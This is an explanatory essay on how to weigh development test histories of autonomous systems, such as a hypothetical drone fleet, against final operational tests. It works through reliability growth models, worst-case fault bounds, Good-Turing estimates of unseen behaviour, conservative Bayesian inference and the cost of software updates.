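1. A final round of tests covers only a small part of the state space.
2. Earlier trials tested close ancestors of the final system, so their results bear on it.
3. If engineers found failures, explained them and stopped them from recurring, they probably understand the system well enough to predict its behaviour in some untried situations.
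4. If the system responded soundly to situations that nobody had prepared it for, it probably has some general competence.

Therefore, a good history and a good final test together justify more confidence than the final test alone.

Few dispute that a final test covers only a small part of the conditions a system could meet, but older trials are not necessarily valuable, because they may have covered the same part. If the commander is worried about strong wind, 900 calm nights from the developers' records add little to 100 calm nights of operational testing.

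### Trials of earlier versions

Suppose the drones never met over a pad in those 1,000 nights. An evaluator who counts only the 100 operational nights cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 per cent. Counting all 1,000 nights lowers that figure to 0.3 per cent, but only if no software change during testing affected how the drones choose pads.

That condition is hard to check. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists assumptions that AI agents challenge, including that test evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) criticises the two simple responses to a change, keeping all the old evidence and throwing it all away.

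If a system improved because engineers kept changing it, most of its test record describes versions that nobody will field. The record is then mainly useful as evidence of whether the engineers can explain what their system does and predict what a change will do. That evidence remains relevant to the next version if the same people build it in much the same way.

### Faults that stay fixed

Two imaginary fleets show why the earlier test history matters. Each has completed thirty clean nights since its latest software change. In the first fleet, engineers had earlier found, explained and fixed three different faults, none of which has recurred. In the second, drones kept meeting over a pad on about four nights in a hundred despite three attempted fixes, and the latest change is the fourth attempt. If that attempt left the rate unchanged, the fleet still had a 29 per cent chance of thirty clean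 nights.

The two fleets have identical final test results, but an evaluator who has read their test histories has good reason to prefer the first. Numerical models can estimate how much weight such a history deserves. Tate and colleagues explain the preference by arguing that successful fixes suggest the developers accurately understand cause and effect inside the system, while repeated failures to fix a problem cast doubt on that understanding. Waymo's cars were still honking at one another after at least two software updates, which by this standard gave reason to doubt that the engineers fully understood the interaction.

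A fault can also disappear without the system having improved, perhaps because the wind that caused it never returned or because the fix moved the problem elsewhere. Tate and colleagues therefore want evidence that a fix does not make other checks start failing. This protects only against behaviour that somebody is checking. If nobody is checking the fence, a fix that makes the drones queue at a distance could improve the pad record while any new trouble at the fence goes unnoticed.

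Rare failures are a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose one fault spoils 5 nights in 100 and another spoils 1 night in 2,000. When the engineers remove the first, the overall failure rate falls about a hundredfold, from 5.05 to 0.05 per cent, but the second fault is as common as before. Trials tend to find frequent faults first, so a steep improvement mostly reflects their removal. Unwanted emergent behaviour may need an unusual combination of conditions, in which case it is likely to be among the faults that remain.

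Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping a separate record for each kind of failure. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) suggests tracking major failures, minor failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions over time. Low-level records also help if the rare fault leaves traces, such as near misses. If it leaves none, the evaluator can rely only on the number of relevant trials in which the fault did not appear.

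### Whether a machine can be judged like a trainee

The last step in the argument, from sound responses to general competence, is based on experience with people. Tate and colleagues write that consistently appropriate responses to unforeseen situations are an important sign of true learning, as they are in human trainees. In the companion volume, they rate responding gracefully to the unexpected as much stronger evidence than succeeding in a planned mission.

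The companion volume uses teenage drivers as an example. For the first 151 days, a new driver in Maryland could not carry passengers under 18 from outside the immediate family without a qualified supervisor. The state also limited driving between midnight and 5 am, and an accident or traffic offence restarted the 18-month provisional period. The driver thus earned wider permission through a record of safe driving as well as a test.

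This scheme works partly because examiners already know a great deal about people. Scheidt and Piatko note in their appendix that the scheme developed over a long time through observation of many teenage drivers. *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2019) adds that anyone who has reached 18 has had many years of field testing. We expect that person to walk on sand, snow and asphalt because people have a general method of walking. We cannot assume that a machine has one, so we need evidence.

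This is a good objection to judging a machine by the equivalent of a short driving test, because it weakens the inference from a few sound responses to general competence. It is a weaker objection to counting the whole history, since an evaluator who knows little about how such machines behave needs a longer record. Machines also have an advantage over human drivers, because a hundred drones with identical software can contribute to one record, while each new driver starts a new one.

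Porter and colleagues give an example of how that inference can fail. In many places, a kerb or bank raises the ground at the edge of the road. A driverless car trained and tested there might learn to look for the rise and appear to detect road edges perfectly. At a cliff there is no rise, so the car would drive off. Its test history could be long, consistent and steadily improving, and more tests on roads with kerbs would extend that history without exposing the fault.

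*What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019) calls for "the right behavior for the right reasons", because the reasons carry over to situations that nobody will test. It cites an analysis of which parts of the camera image affected the steering in PilotNet, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia. PilotNet almost entirely ignored the road surface and relied on features that showed where the road was not. A tester who knows this can look for roads where those features are missing.

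Porter and colleagues add that good performance the testers could not have predicted lowers confidence in predictions as much as bad performance does. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sound response to a surprise is strong evidence of dependability, but it becomes easier if the testers write down what they expect before each unfamiliar trial. A drone that copes with its first hailstorm in the way they predicted supports their account of how it works, but if it copes in some other way, it may have been lucky, and they should find out why it coped before counting the trial in its favour.

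Porter and colleagues prefer a comparison with medical residents, who work under supervision before they work alone. For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate, they would field the least risky useful capability first. While using it, the system records what it would have done with its riskier capabilities, and evaluators judge those decisions before allowing it to use any of the riskier capabilities.

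This would add many realistic situations to the record at little risk, but it suits emergent behaviour less well. Ten drones might each record a sensible intention to fly to the nearest empty pad. Evaluators could compare the records and see that several drones had chosen the same pad, but not what the drones would have done next, because none of them flew there and the others had nothing to react to.

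### How performance changes as a machine learns

Menzies and Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (2005), propose five criteria for checking systems that adapt. According to Tate and colleagues, one of them, called "learning rates", concerns how a system's learning changes as it processes more data. (Machine-learning engineers also use "learning rate" for a setting that controls the size of each adjustment during training, which is a different thing.)

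Suppose two drones learn to land in gusty wind, and each lands safely in 95 per cent of its final tests. The first reached 95 per cent after 1,000 practice landings and stayed there for the next 5,000. The second has swung between 85 and 97 per cent throughout. A final test might not reveal this difference, but the second drone's score next month is much harder to predict.

Tate and colleagues apply a similar idea to the numerical weights in a learning algorithm, which should converge over time. If the weights keep oscillating, an evaluator should count that against the system even if its choices have been reasonable so far.

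The learning-rate criterion supports the general case for keeping a history, but it covers less than the "long arc" does. It describes what one system does with more data, whereas a development record also includes the engineers' redesigns. A level curve may mean only that the system has learned all it can from the practice situations. Another of the five criteria, performance on data not seen in training, helps with this. Neither criterion protects much against a patient enemy, who, as Tate and colleagues warn, could teach a system bad habits while little is at stake and exploit them later.

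### Records that leave out the bad nights

A test history is persuasive only if it is complete. Suppose a fleet fails on one night in twenty, and its developers run ten separate thirty-night trials. Each trial has about a 21 per cent chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 91 per cent. Developers who reported only their best trial could therefore present a clean record without falsifying any results.

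Engineers may omit failures without meaning to deceive anyone. They may discount a bad night's results, blaming a faulty battery or a badly planned trial, or they may start keeping proper records only once the system works reasonably well. Starting records late especially weakens the argument of Tate and colleagues, because it removes the failures and fixes that are supposed to show how well the engineers understand the system. It can also make a project with a troubled past look as if it went smoothly from the start.

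Tate and colleagues' main defence is to begin a dated series of assessments earlier in development than usual. They also want the measuring equipment to stay in place until the developers have made the case it supports. Tate also quotes a 2004 standard for software reliability, under which developers should build their case as they make decisions. The standard does not accept "a retrospective justification of the solution".

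Automatic recording makes it harder to leave things out of the test history. Porter and colleagues recommend that nearly all autonomous systems have built-in equipment to record their inputs, internal states and decisions, along with a secure way to collect and store the data. Early on, testers may need to record almost everything because they do not yet know which variables matter, but they can record less later. The same equipment can collect data from exercises and real missions, which an evaluator would otherwise never see.

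The recordings are also a target. An enemy who read them might work out how the system makes decisions, and one who altered them might corrupt its later training or evaluation.

Recorded data does not help an evaluator who has no right to see it. Porter and colleagues report that commercial secrecy had already made several otherwise understandable systems opaque to their testers. They want testers to have rights to the decision-making software, the learning process and the data that both produce. An evaluator with those rights could also ask for a complete, numbered list of trials with a reason for every exclusion, which would show how many trials the best one was chosen from.

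### Systems tuned to their own tests

Even a complete test record can mislead if the developers used the tests to adjust the system. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several driverless-car companies, recommends turning vehicle logs, failures and newly encountered situations into further tests. This is sensible because engineers need to know that an old fault has not returned. But each time they adjust the car until it passes those tests, its score becomes a poorer guide to how it will handle other situations.

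Porter and colleagues describe a related problem. Over-optimising a system can improve its performance on one task, but the system then becomes harder to upgrade or to transfer to a similar task. They advise testers to measure flexibility as well as performance.

The obvious remedy is to hold some tests back from the developers. For the drones, these might include a different arrangement of pads, an unfamiliar wind pattern and a night when one drone is missing. If the fleet does much worse on these than on the developers' tests of similar difficulty, its improvement was probably specific to the tests it had practised.

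Held-back tests become less informative the more they are used. If the developers see the details of a failure and fix it, that test no longer shows how the system handles conditions it wasn't prepared for. Even if they learn only whether the system passed, repeated attempts give it more chances to pass by luck. A fleet that fails on one night in twenty has a 99 per cent chance of passing a thirty-night test at least once in twenty attempts. Testers therefore need to replace the secret conditions from time to time and count every attempt.

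### Developers' data in an operational evaluation

Operational testers are independent partly so that they can disagree with the people who built the system. If they rely on the developers' results, they may take on the developers' mistakes. A simulator that leaves out gusts, or a grader that misses brief encounters over the pads, will produce reassuring results for developers and testers alike.

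Testers can use the data more safely if they have the original recordings as well as the scores, because they can then grade the trials again by their own standard. If more than 5 per cent of the trials scored as passes were really failures, checking 59 recordings of those trials at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. This check would not reveal anything the cameras missed or any fault in a simulator, so testers would still need to repeat some of the trials with their own equipment and in real conditions.

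US guidance is now somewhat closer to the position of Tate and colleagues. The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 treats testing as a continuum across a system's life and recommends gathering evidence in repeated rounds. It suggests plotting performance over time to predict when a system will be good enough, and it likens certifying a system one task at a time to the way human operators qualify in stages. It warns that most models of improvement do not account for changes in the environment and that simple models may not suit complex systems.

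The guidebook still describes testing in realistic missions, alongside other crewed and uncrewed equipment, as the final evaluation. It is written mainly for government developmental testers, is explicitly not a directive, and does not cover organisational roles. It contains no binding rule on how much weight an operational evaluator should give the developers' data.

The Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 similarly includes both a shared repository of failures and a duty for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions.

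## Calculating what a record of improvement is worth

Suppose the drones have failed 100 times in 2,500 hours of testing, mostly early on, and the engineers have worked on each fault as it appeared. Dividing failures by hours gives 0.04 failures an hour, but that average includes older versions with faults that have since gone. To estimate the current failure rate, the evaluator needs a model of how failures become rarer.

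### A straight line on logarithmic paper

In 1962, J. T. Duane published failure data from several systems under development. According to ReliaSoft's *Duane Model*, a plot of the average time between failures against total operating time, with both on logarithmic scales, gave a straight line. A straight line on such a graph means that the number of failures follows a power law:

expected failures by time *t* = *kt*^*b*

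The constant *k* sets the scale, and *b* describes the trend. If *b* is 1, the system is not improving. If *b* is below 1, failures are becoming rarer, and if it is above 1, they are becoming more common. The current failure rate is the slope of this curve:

failure rate at time *t* = *kbt*^(*b* − 1)

With *k* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, the failure rate is 1 divided by the square root of *t*. After 100 hours, the model gives 20 failures and a current rate of 0.1 an hour. After 2,500 hours, it gives 100 failures and a current rate of 0.02 an hour, which is half the average to date of 0.04. The current rate is always *b* times the average to date, so in this example taking the improvement into account halves the estimated failure rate.

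Larry Crow, whose method came from the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned Duane's line into a probability model. This let testers apply statistical procedures to it, as ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* explains. JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026) gives the same formula for the failure rate and traces it to a 1981 US military handbook. According to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*, testers can count missions instead of hours for equipment that works in separate missions.

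Under this model, improvement soon becomes very slow. With *b* = 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as much total testing, so reducing it from 0.02 to 0.01 failures per hour means extending the test from 2,500 hours to 10,000. Reaching a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours would take 100 million hours of testing, or more than 11,000 years on one machine. By then the engineers would have dealt with about 20,000 failures.

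That forecast is also very sensitive to *b*, so the model is much better for estimating the present failure rate than for predicting a distant one. A hundred failures narrow *b* only to between about 0.4 and 0.6. If the rate at 2,500 hours is 0.02 per hour, reaching one failure in 10,000 hours takes about 17 million hours with *b* = 0.4 and 1.4 billion with *b* = 0.6.

A falling average failure rate can also give a false impression of progress. Suppose a system has 20 failures in its first few hours and then settles at a constant 0.02 failures an hour. Its average to date is about 0.22 after 100 hours, 0.04 after 1,000 and 0.022 after 10,000. The average keeps falling, although the system stopped improving on the first day. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, uses 56 failures from Crow to demonstrate a model in which a short period of improvement is followed by a constant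 failure rate. An evaluator should therefore plot the failures in each period as well as the running average.

Failures may also rise when testers move the drones from calm nights to windy ones, even if the software has improved. ReliaSoft describes the Crow-AMSAA model as a way to track reliability within one test phase, not across phases.

The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) presents growth methods for planning, evaluating and controlling reliability during development. Using them to decide that a system is safe is harder to justify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) fits growth models to 51 months of Waymo's "disengagements" (when a human driver takes over from the software) and concludes that the models could help plan tests.

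A year later, Zhao and Lorenzo Strigini, with others, argued in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* against using such trends to judge safety. Disengagements depend on the driver as well as the car. As the car gets better, drivers may trust it more, pay less attention and intervene less often, even when they should. A downward trend also does not mean that every update was an improvement. The forecast matters most just after the latest update, but if that update has made the car much worse, the forecast will not change until the car starts to fail.

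### A limit that depends only on the number of faults

Growth curves extrapolate from the times of past failures. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) instead derives a limit on the failure rate from only the number of faults at the start, *N*, and the hours of use since then, *t*.

Take a single fault that causes failures at an average rate of *r* an hour, and suppose that engineers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives *t* hours is *e*^(−*rt*), where *e* is about 2.718. It can cause later failures only if it survives, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after *t* hours is

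*re*^(−*rt*)

If *r* is high, the fault has almost certainly gone. If *r* is low, the fault is probably still there but seldom does anything. The worst fault lies in between. Differentiating the expression with respect to *r* and setting the result to zero gives

(1 − *rt*)*e*^(−*rt*) = 0

so the worst value of *r* is 1/*t*, and the contribution is then 1/(*et*). No fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate. Adding up *N* faults gives

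expected failure rate after *t* hours ≤ *N*/(*et*)

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours, the limit is 100/27,183, or about 0.0037 failures an hour, which is one every 272 hours. In the worst case, each fault would cause a failure once in 10,000 hours on average. About 37 faults would remain after 10,000 hours, and together they would cause failures at a rate of about 37 per 10,000 hours.

Doubling the hours halves this limit, whereas the power law with *b* = 0.5 needs four times the hours. Bringing the limit down to one failure in 10,000 hours takes about 368,000 hours, compared with 100 million under the power law. The worst case gives the more hopeful answer because Bishop and Bloomfield assume a fixed number of faults, while under the power law faults never run out. If each failure in the earlier example had come from a different fault, all hundred faults would have appeared by 2,500 hours.

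The proof assumes that the mix of situations stays the same, that removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures, and that engineers find and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield also worked out what happens when some of these assumptions do not hold. If a fault has to cause *d* failures before anyone finds it, the limit is *d* times as high. If the system enters a new mode of use, the hours spent in other modes don't count towards the limit.

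A bad fix has a large effect at first. Suppose a correction at hour 9,990 introduces a new fault. By hour 10,000 the new fault has been through only ten hours of use, so its limit is 1/(10*e*), or 0.037 failures an hour. That is ten times the limit for the original hundred faults combined. The effect shrinks with further use, which is why Bishop and Bloomfield think their limit is fairly robust over the long term. That long-term robustness is less reassuring to an evaluator who has to decide soon after the last software update.

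They compared the limit with several failure records. In an experiment with three versions of a program that contained 31 distinct faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the limit required. One was far shorter because of a fault that a correction had introduced. The software in a type of telephone exchange was sometimes more than ten times as reliable as the limit implied, but it did worse when new exchanges opened and used the software in new ways.

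In these comparisons, Bishop and Bloomfield based *N* on faults that people had already found, in some cases increasing the count by half. An evaluator has to estimate *N* in advance, perhaps from the length of the program. Such an estimate is especially doubtful for emergent behaviour. The rule that sends a drone to the nearest empty pad is correct for one drone, so a programmer counting likely mistakes in the code may leave it out.

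### The chance of seeing something new

An evaluator who is worried about emergent behaviour may also ask how likely the next mission is to show a kind of behaviour that nobody has seen in any earlier mission. This probability is called the missing mass. Ecologists have the same problem with species that are absent from a sample, and people who build language models have it with unfamiliar words, as Skorski (2020), in *Revisiting Concentration of Missing Mass*, notes. The usual answer is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953:

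missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of trials

Suppose testers sort 600 missions by what the drones did and find six kinds of behaviour that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next mission shows a new kind of behaviour is 6/600, or 1 per cent.

This works because any of the 600 missions could have come last. The last mission's behaviour would have been new to the testers only if none of the other 599 had shown it, and that is true of six of the 600 missions. If a single mission can show several odd behaviours, the same ratio estimates the average number of new ones per mission, and *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) provides a confidence interval for that estimate.

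The 1 per cent estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the hardest mix of behaviours, the estimate's average squared error is about 0.61 divided by the number of trials. With 600 missions, the typical error in that case is about 3 percentage points, three times the estimate.

General confidence bounds are looser still. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the result that the probability of the missing mass exceeding its expected value by *x* or more is at most *e*^(−*x*²*n*) over *n* trials. For 600 missions and a probability of 5 per cent, *x* is about 7 percentage points. The number of behaviours seen once also varies by chance, and a bound that also allows for this gives an upper limit of about 20 per cent.

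Testers can get a tighter limit by splitting the record. They list every kind of behaviour seen in the first 300 missions, then count how many of the next 300 show something not on the list. Because the list is fixed, each later mission is an ordinary pass-or-fail trial. If five of them show something new, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the missing mass was below 3.5 per cent. Adding the later discoveries to the list can only lower it.

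If no behaviour occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, but this does not prove that nothing new can happen. A behaviour that occurs on one mission in 10,000 has a 94 per cent chance of never appearing in 600 missions, and until it appears it has no effect on the estimate. Even if the second 300 missions had shown nothing new, the 95 per cent limit would still have been 1 per cent. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that further assumptions about the mix of behaviours are needed to guarantee that the estimate becomes proportionally accurate as trials accumulate. Testers usually cannot check those assumptions for behaviour they have never seen.

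The result also depends on how testers sort what they see. If they sort missions only into "landed" and "did not land", they will soon have no behaviours that occurred only once. If they count every slightly different flight path as a separate behaviour, all 600 missions will be unique and the estimate will be 100 per cent. They should settle the categories before looking at the results, and make them fine enough to separate behaviours that matter. The estimate also includes harmless surprises, so a missing mass of 1 per cent does not mean a 1 per cent chance of an accident.

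### Starting from the least favourable belief

These calculations make little use of what engineers know from design reviews, simulations or mathematical proofs, but Bayesian methods can include it. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, report developing such methods for the Pentagon's operational test office to combine contractors' and developmental tests with operational ones. But Bayesian methods require a complete prior, which usually contains more detail than anyone can defend. When the record has few or no failures, those details can largely determine the answer.

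Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by letting the assessor state only what they can justify, such as being 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than some target. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues helped develop it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the assessor uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion after the tests.

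Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's question of whether driverless cars are deadlier than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose engineers aimed for a car a hundred times safer, and an assessor is 90 per cent confident before road testing that they succeeded.

The least favourable prior puts all of that 90 per cent exactly at the target, because the assessor has not claimed that the car is any better than that. It puts the other 10 per cent just above the human rate. A car there is too dangerous to accept, but it is the kind of unacceptable car most likely to get through a test without a death. If *g* is the target rate, *p* is the human rate and *n* is the number of miles without a death, then

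odds that the car is safe enough = starting odds × [(1 − *g*)/(1 − *p*)]^*n*

The starting odds are 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The odds must therefore increase by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10 per cent confidence has odds of 1 to 9, which must increase by a factor of 171. That takes 476 million miles. The zero-failure formula, which ignores prior confidence, gives 275 million.

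Covering 69 million miles without a death would be weak evidence on its own, because a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47 per cent chance of doing it. The assessor would have held most of their final confidence before the test, so that earlier confidence needs solid grounds. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Also, no number of miles without a death can support a death rate below the original target, since the assessor has given no grounds for believing in one.

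To support a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the assessor with 90 per cent confidence needs about 186 million miles if no death occurs, but 3.9 billion miles if one does. The requirement rises so much because the death changes which prior is least favourable. The new one assigns 90 per cent probability to cars so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not one of them.

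The most cautious prior depends on the evidence and on the question. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues warn that if an assessor takes the least favourable prior for one question, such as the average failure rate, and reuses it for another, such as confidence in a limit, the answer will be too optimistic.

Researchers have since extended the method to imperfect evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with trials that may not be independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider records that leave out the type of failure. In their example, a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record only that four decisions were wrong. Salako and Muhammad found that such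 logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### When the new version is probably better

An assessor also needs to know how much the results of older versions support the latest one. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues calculated this for a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death before its makers updated it. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further testing to support the same claim about it. One who is 99 per cent sure needs another 19 million miles, and one who is 80 per cent sure needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

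The last figure, which looks paradoxical, arises because the assessor had 90 per cent confidence in the old version's design but believes only that the new version is probably no worse. The two doubts, of 10 and 20 per cent, can add up, so the assessor can count on only 70 per cent confidence that both versions meet the target.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied the same problem for systems that act on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99 per cent confident that the old system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. They calculated the highest average chance of failure consistent with those beliefs:

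| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case chance of failure per demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

A few clean tests greatly reduce the worst-case failure rate, because they rule out the possibility that the new system is very unreliable. Further tests alone cannot bring it below one failure in 1,000 demands. The assessor has claimed only that the old system is better than this limit and that the new one is no worse, so they could both be at the limit. To get below it, the assessor needs evidence about how good the old system might be. For example, if they can also justify 50 per cent confidence that the old system has no faults, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to about one failure in 27,000 demands.

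Littlewood and colleagues also found that assessors who are certain the new system is better will be too optimistic if they use their beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even though this seems cautious. The new system may be better only because the engineers removed the worst possibilities, leaving a moderately unreliable system that can pass many tests. In one example, the old system's expected failure rate is about one in 1,000, and the new system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. The worst case for the new system is then about 26 failures per million demands, whereas reusing the old prior gives about 9.

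### Two fleets with the same final test

The records of two hypothetical fleets show how much these methods' results can differ. Each fleet fails on 30 of its 900 nights in development, then completes a final test of 60 nights without a failure.

| Nights | Failures, steady fleet | Failures, erratic fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 10 | 2 |
| 101–250 | 6 | 9 |
| 251–400 | 4 | 1 |
| 401–650 | 6 | 14 |
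| 651–900 | 4 | 4 |
| Final test (60 nights) | 0 | 0 |

In the steady fleet, the 30 failures came from 30 different faults, and the engineers fixed each one the first time it appeared. In the erratic fleet, the 30 failures came from six faults, each of which caused five failures because the early fixes did not work.

| Calculation | Steady fleet | Erratic fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure rate the final test cannot rule out | 4.9% | 4.9% |
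| Average failure rate in development | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Power-law estimate of the rate at night 900 | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Worst-case bound, assuming 60 faults at the start | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| Good-Turing estimate from failures in development | 3.3% | 0% |
| Conservative Bayesian confidence that the rate is below 5% | 96% | 73% |

The power law can distinguish the fleets because it takes account of when the failures happened, which the final test and the overall average do not. The best fit for the steady fleet has *b* close to 0.5, so its current failure rate is about half its average. For the erratic fleet *b* is close to 1, which indicates almost no improvement. If both fleets entered service without further changes, these estimates imply about 17 failures in the next 1,000 nights for the steady fleet and 32 for the erratic one.

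Even that may be too favourable to the erratic fleet, because its failures vary more from period to period than a smooth curve allows for. It once failed only once in 150 nights, then 14 times in the next 250. At the failure rate of those 150 nights, it would have a 67 per cent chance of completing the final test without a failure. The clean result may mean that the last fix worked, or only that the test fell in another good period.

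The worst-case bound would be the same for both fleets if the engineers had always removed a fault as soon as it caused a failure. They did so in the steady fleet, but in the erratic fleet each fault caused five failures before they removed it, which makes the bound five times as high. At 11.5 per cent, the bound is higher than the erratic fleet's failure rate in any period, so it is of no use to the evaluator.

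The erratic fleet looks better on the Good-Turing estimate. None of its faults occurred exactly once, so its estimated chance of a new kind of failure is zero. The steady fleet had 30 faults that occurred once in 900 nights, so its estimated chance is one in 30 per night. But most of those faults probably occurred only once because the engineers fixed them. If left alone, a fault that would have spoiled one night in 50 might have appeared 18 times in the 900 nights, and it would then have had no effect on the estimate.

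Good-Turing assumes that every trial draws from the same mix of behaviours, but each fix changes the mix. The estimate can then be too high or too low, since a fix can remove a behaviour or introduce one that could not have appeared on earlier nights. The evaluator should therefore apply it only to nights flown since the last change. For these fleets, that might leave only the 60 nights of the final test, which is too few for a useful limit.

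The Bayesian figures in the last row depend on how the evaluator judged the development record. Before the test, the evaluator was 80 per cent confident that the steady fleet's failure rate was no higher than 2 per cent, which is close to the estimate from its growth curve. The evaluator was 30 per cent confident of the same for the erratic fleet, allowing for the possibility that the latest fix had finally worked. Sixty clean nights multiply the odds by about 6.5 in both cases, so the difference between 96 and 73 per cent comes entirely from that judgement. Someone who began 80 per cent confident in both fleets would end up with 96 per cent for both.

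Zhao, Strigini and colleagues think a growth model could properly supply this kind of starting belief. But someone would first have to show that predictions made with 99 per cent confidence from such models are correct about 99 per cent of the time, and researchers have rarely tested the models at such high confidence levels. The evaluator must also leave the final test out of the data used to fit the growth curve, or the same 60 nights will count twice.

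## Whether past results still apply to the system being fielded

Sixty nights without unwanted behaviour at the end of development are evidence about the fleet that enters service only if it is like the fleet that was tested. Before reusing the result, a reviewer has to compare the software, the surroundings, and the people who use or oppose the system in testing with those in service. The reviewer also has to consider whether the system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

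### Software, surroundings and people

Comparing the software is the easiest of these checks. The reviewer compares a hash of the tested files with a hash of the fielded ones. A hash is a short number calculated from a set of files, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character. The files have to include settings, maps and anything the system has learned. Changing one line in a settings file to lower the drones' charging threshold from 30 to 25 per cent could affect the queue for the pads as much as a new program would. A new type of battery could affect it as much, but comparing hashes would not reveal that change.

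Surroundings are harder to compare, because no two bases are identical and the reviewer has to decide which differences matter. In the earlier example of the power cuts, the same fleet failed twenty times as often at one base as at another. A reviewer can list the conditions of the old tests and mark where the new base falls outside them. If the fleet flew in winds of up to 10 metres per second and the new base often has 14, the old results are weak evidence about the windy nights, though they may still be good evidence about the calm ones.

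People can affect a trial's result even when the result doesn't mention them. Suppose the manufacturer's staff ran the trials and, out of habit, called one drone home early whenever two batteries were running low together. The drones never met over a pad, largely because of the staff, and newly trained guards may not have the same habit. The reviewer should therefore look for manual interventions in the logs and ask what would have happened without them. Opponents can also affect how the system behaves. For example, an intruder who has watched the base for a week might set off alarms along the fence until all the drones run out of charge at the same time.

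Past test results for AI components are especially hard to apply to the system being fielded. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that the components' outputs can be sensitive to small changes in input, and that developers normally change the components' configuration quickly. These factors, along with the opacity of some models, make it harder to generalise from particular tests.

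### The price of an update

Suppose a fleet completes 3,000 missions without a failure, which rules out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The engineers then update the software. The reviewer thinks the update is probably harmless, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it added a fault that strikes once in 100 missions. The expected failure rate from that possible fault is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

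A fairly small doubt about one update has brought back a failure rate as high as the one that 3,000 missions had ruled out.

New missions reduce the doubt. If the fault exists, the chance of *n* clean missions is 0.99ⁿ. If it doesn't, and the system has no other faults, every mission will be clean. The doubt that remains after *n* clean missions is therefore

(0.1 × 0.99ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.9)

After 299 clean missions, 0.99ⁿ is about 0.05 and the reviewer's doubt has fallen from 10 per cent to about 0.55 per cent. This restores most of the lost confidence with a tenth as many missions as the original testing.

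The result is less comforting for rarer faults:

| How often the possible fault strikes | Expected failure rate before new missions | Doubt after 299 clean missions | Expected failure rate after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.033% | 3.9% | 0.013% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 7.6% | 0.008% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001% | 9.7% | 0.001% |

The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 300 missions, for the same reason that the worst fault in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound causes a failure about once in the length of the test. If the update added at most one fault, and the initial doubt was 10 per cent, the expected failure rate after 299 clean missions is at most about 0.013 per cent. That may be good enough if a failure means a scratched drone. If it means a death, the reviewer will worry about a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 missions.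 Reducing the doubt about that fault from 10 per cent to 0.55 per cent takes about 3,000 new clean missions, as many as the original test.

The initial 10 per cent could come from the record of earlier updates. If four of the last forty updates added a fault that somebody later found, 10 per cent is a reasonable start, although it leaves out undiscovered faults. For a team whose fixes often fail, 50 per cent might be fairer, and 299 clean missions would then leave a doubt of 4.7 per cent.

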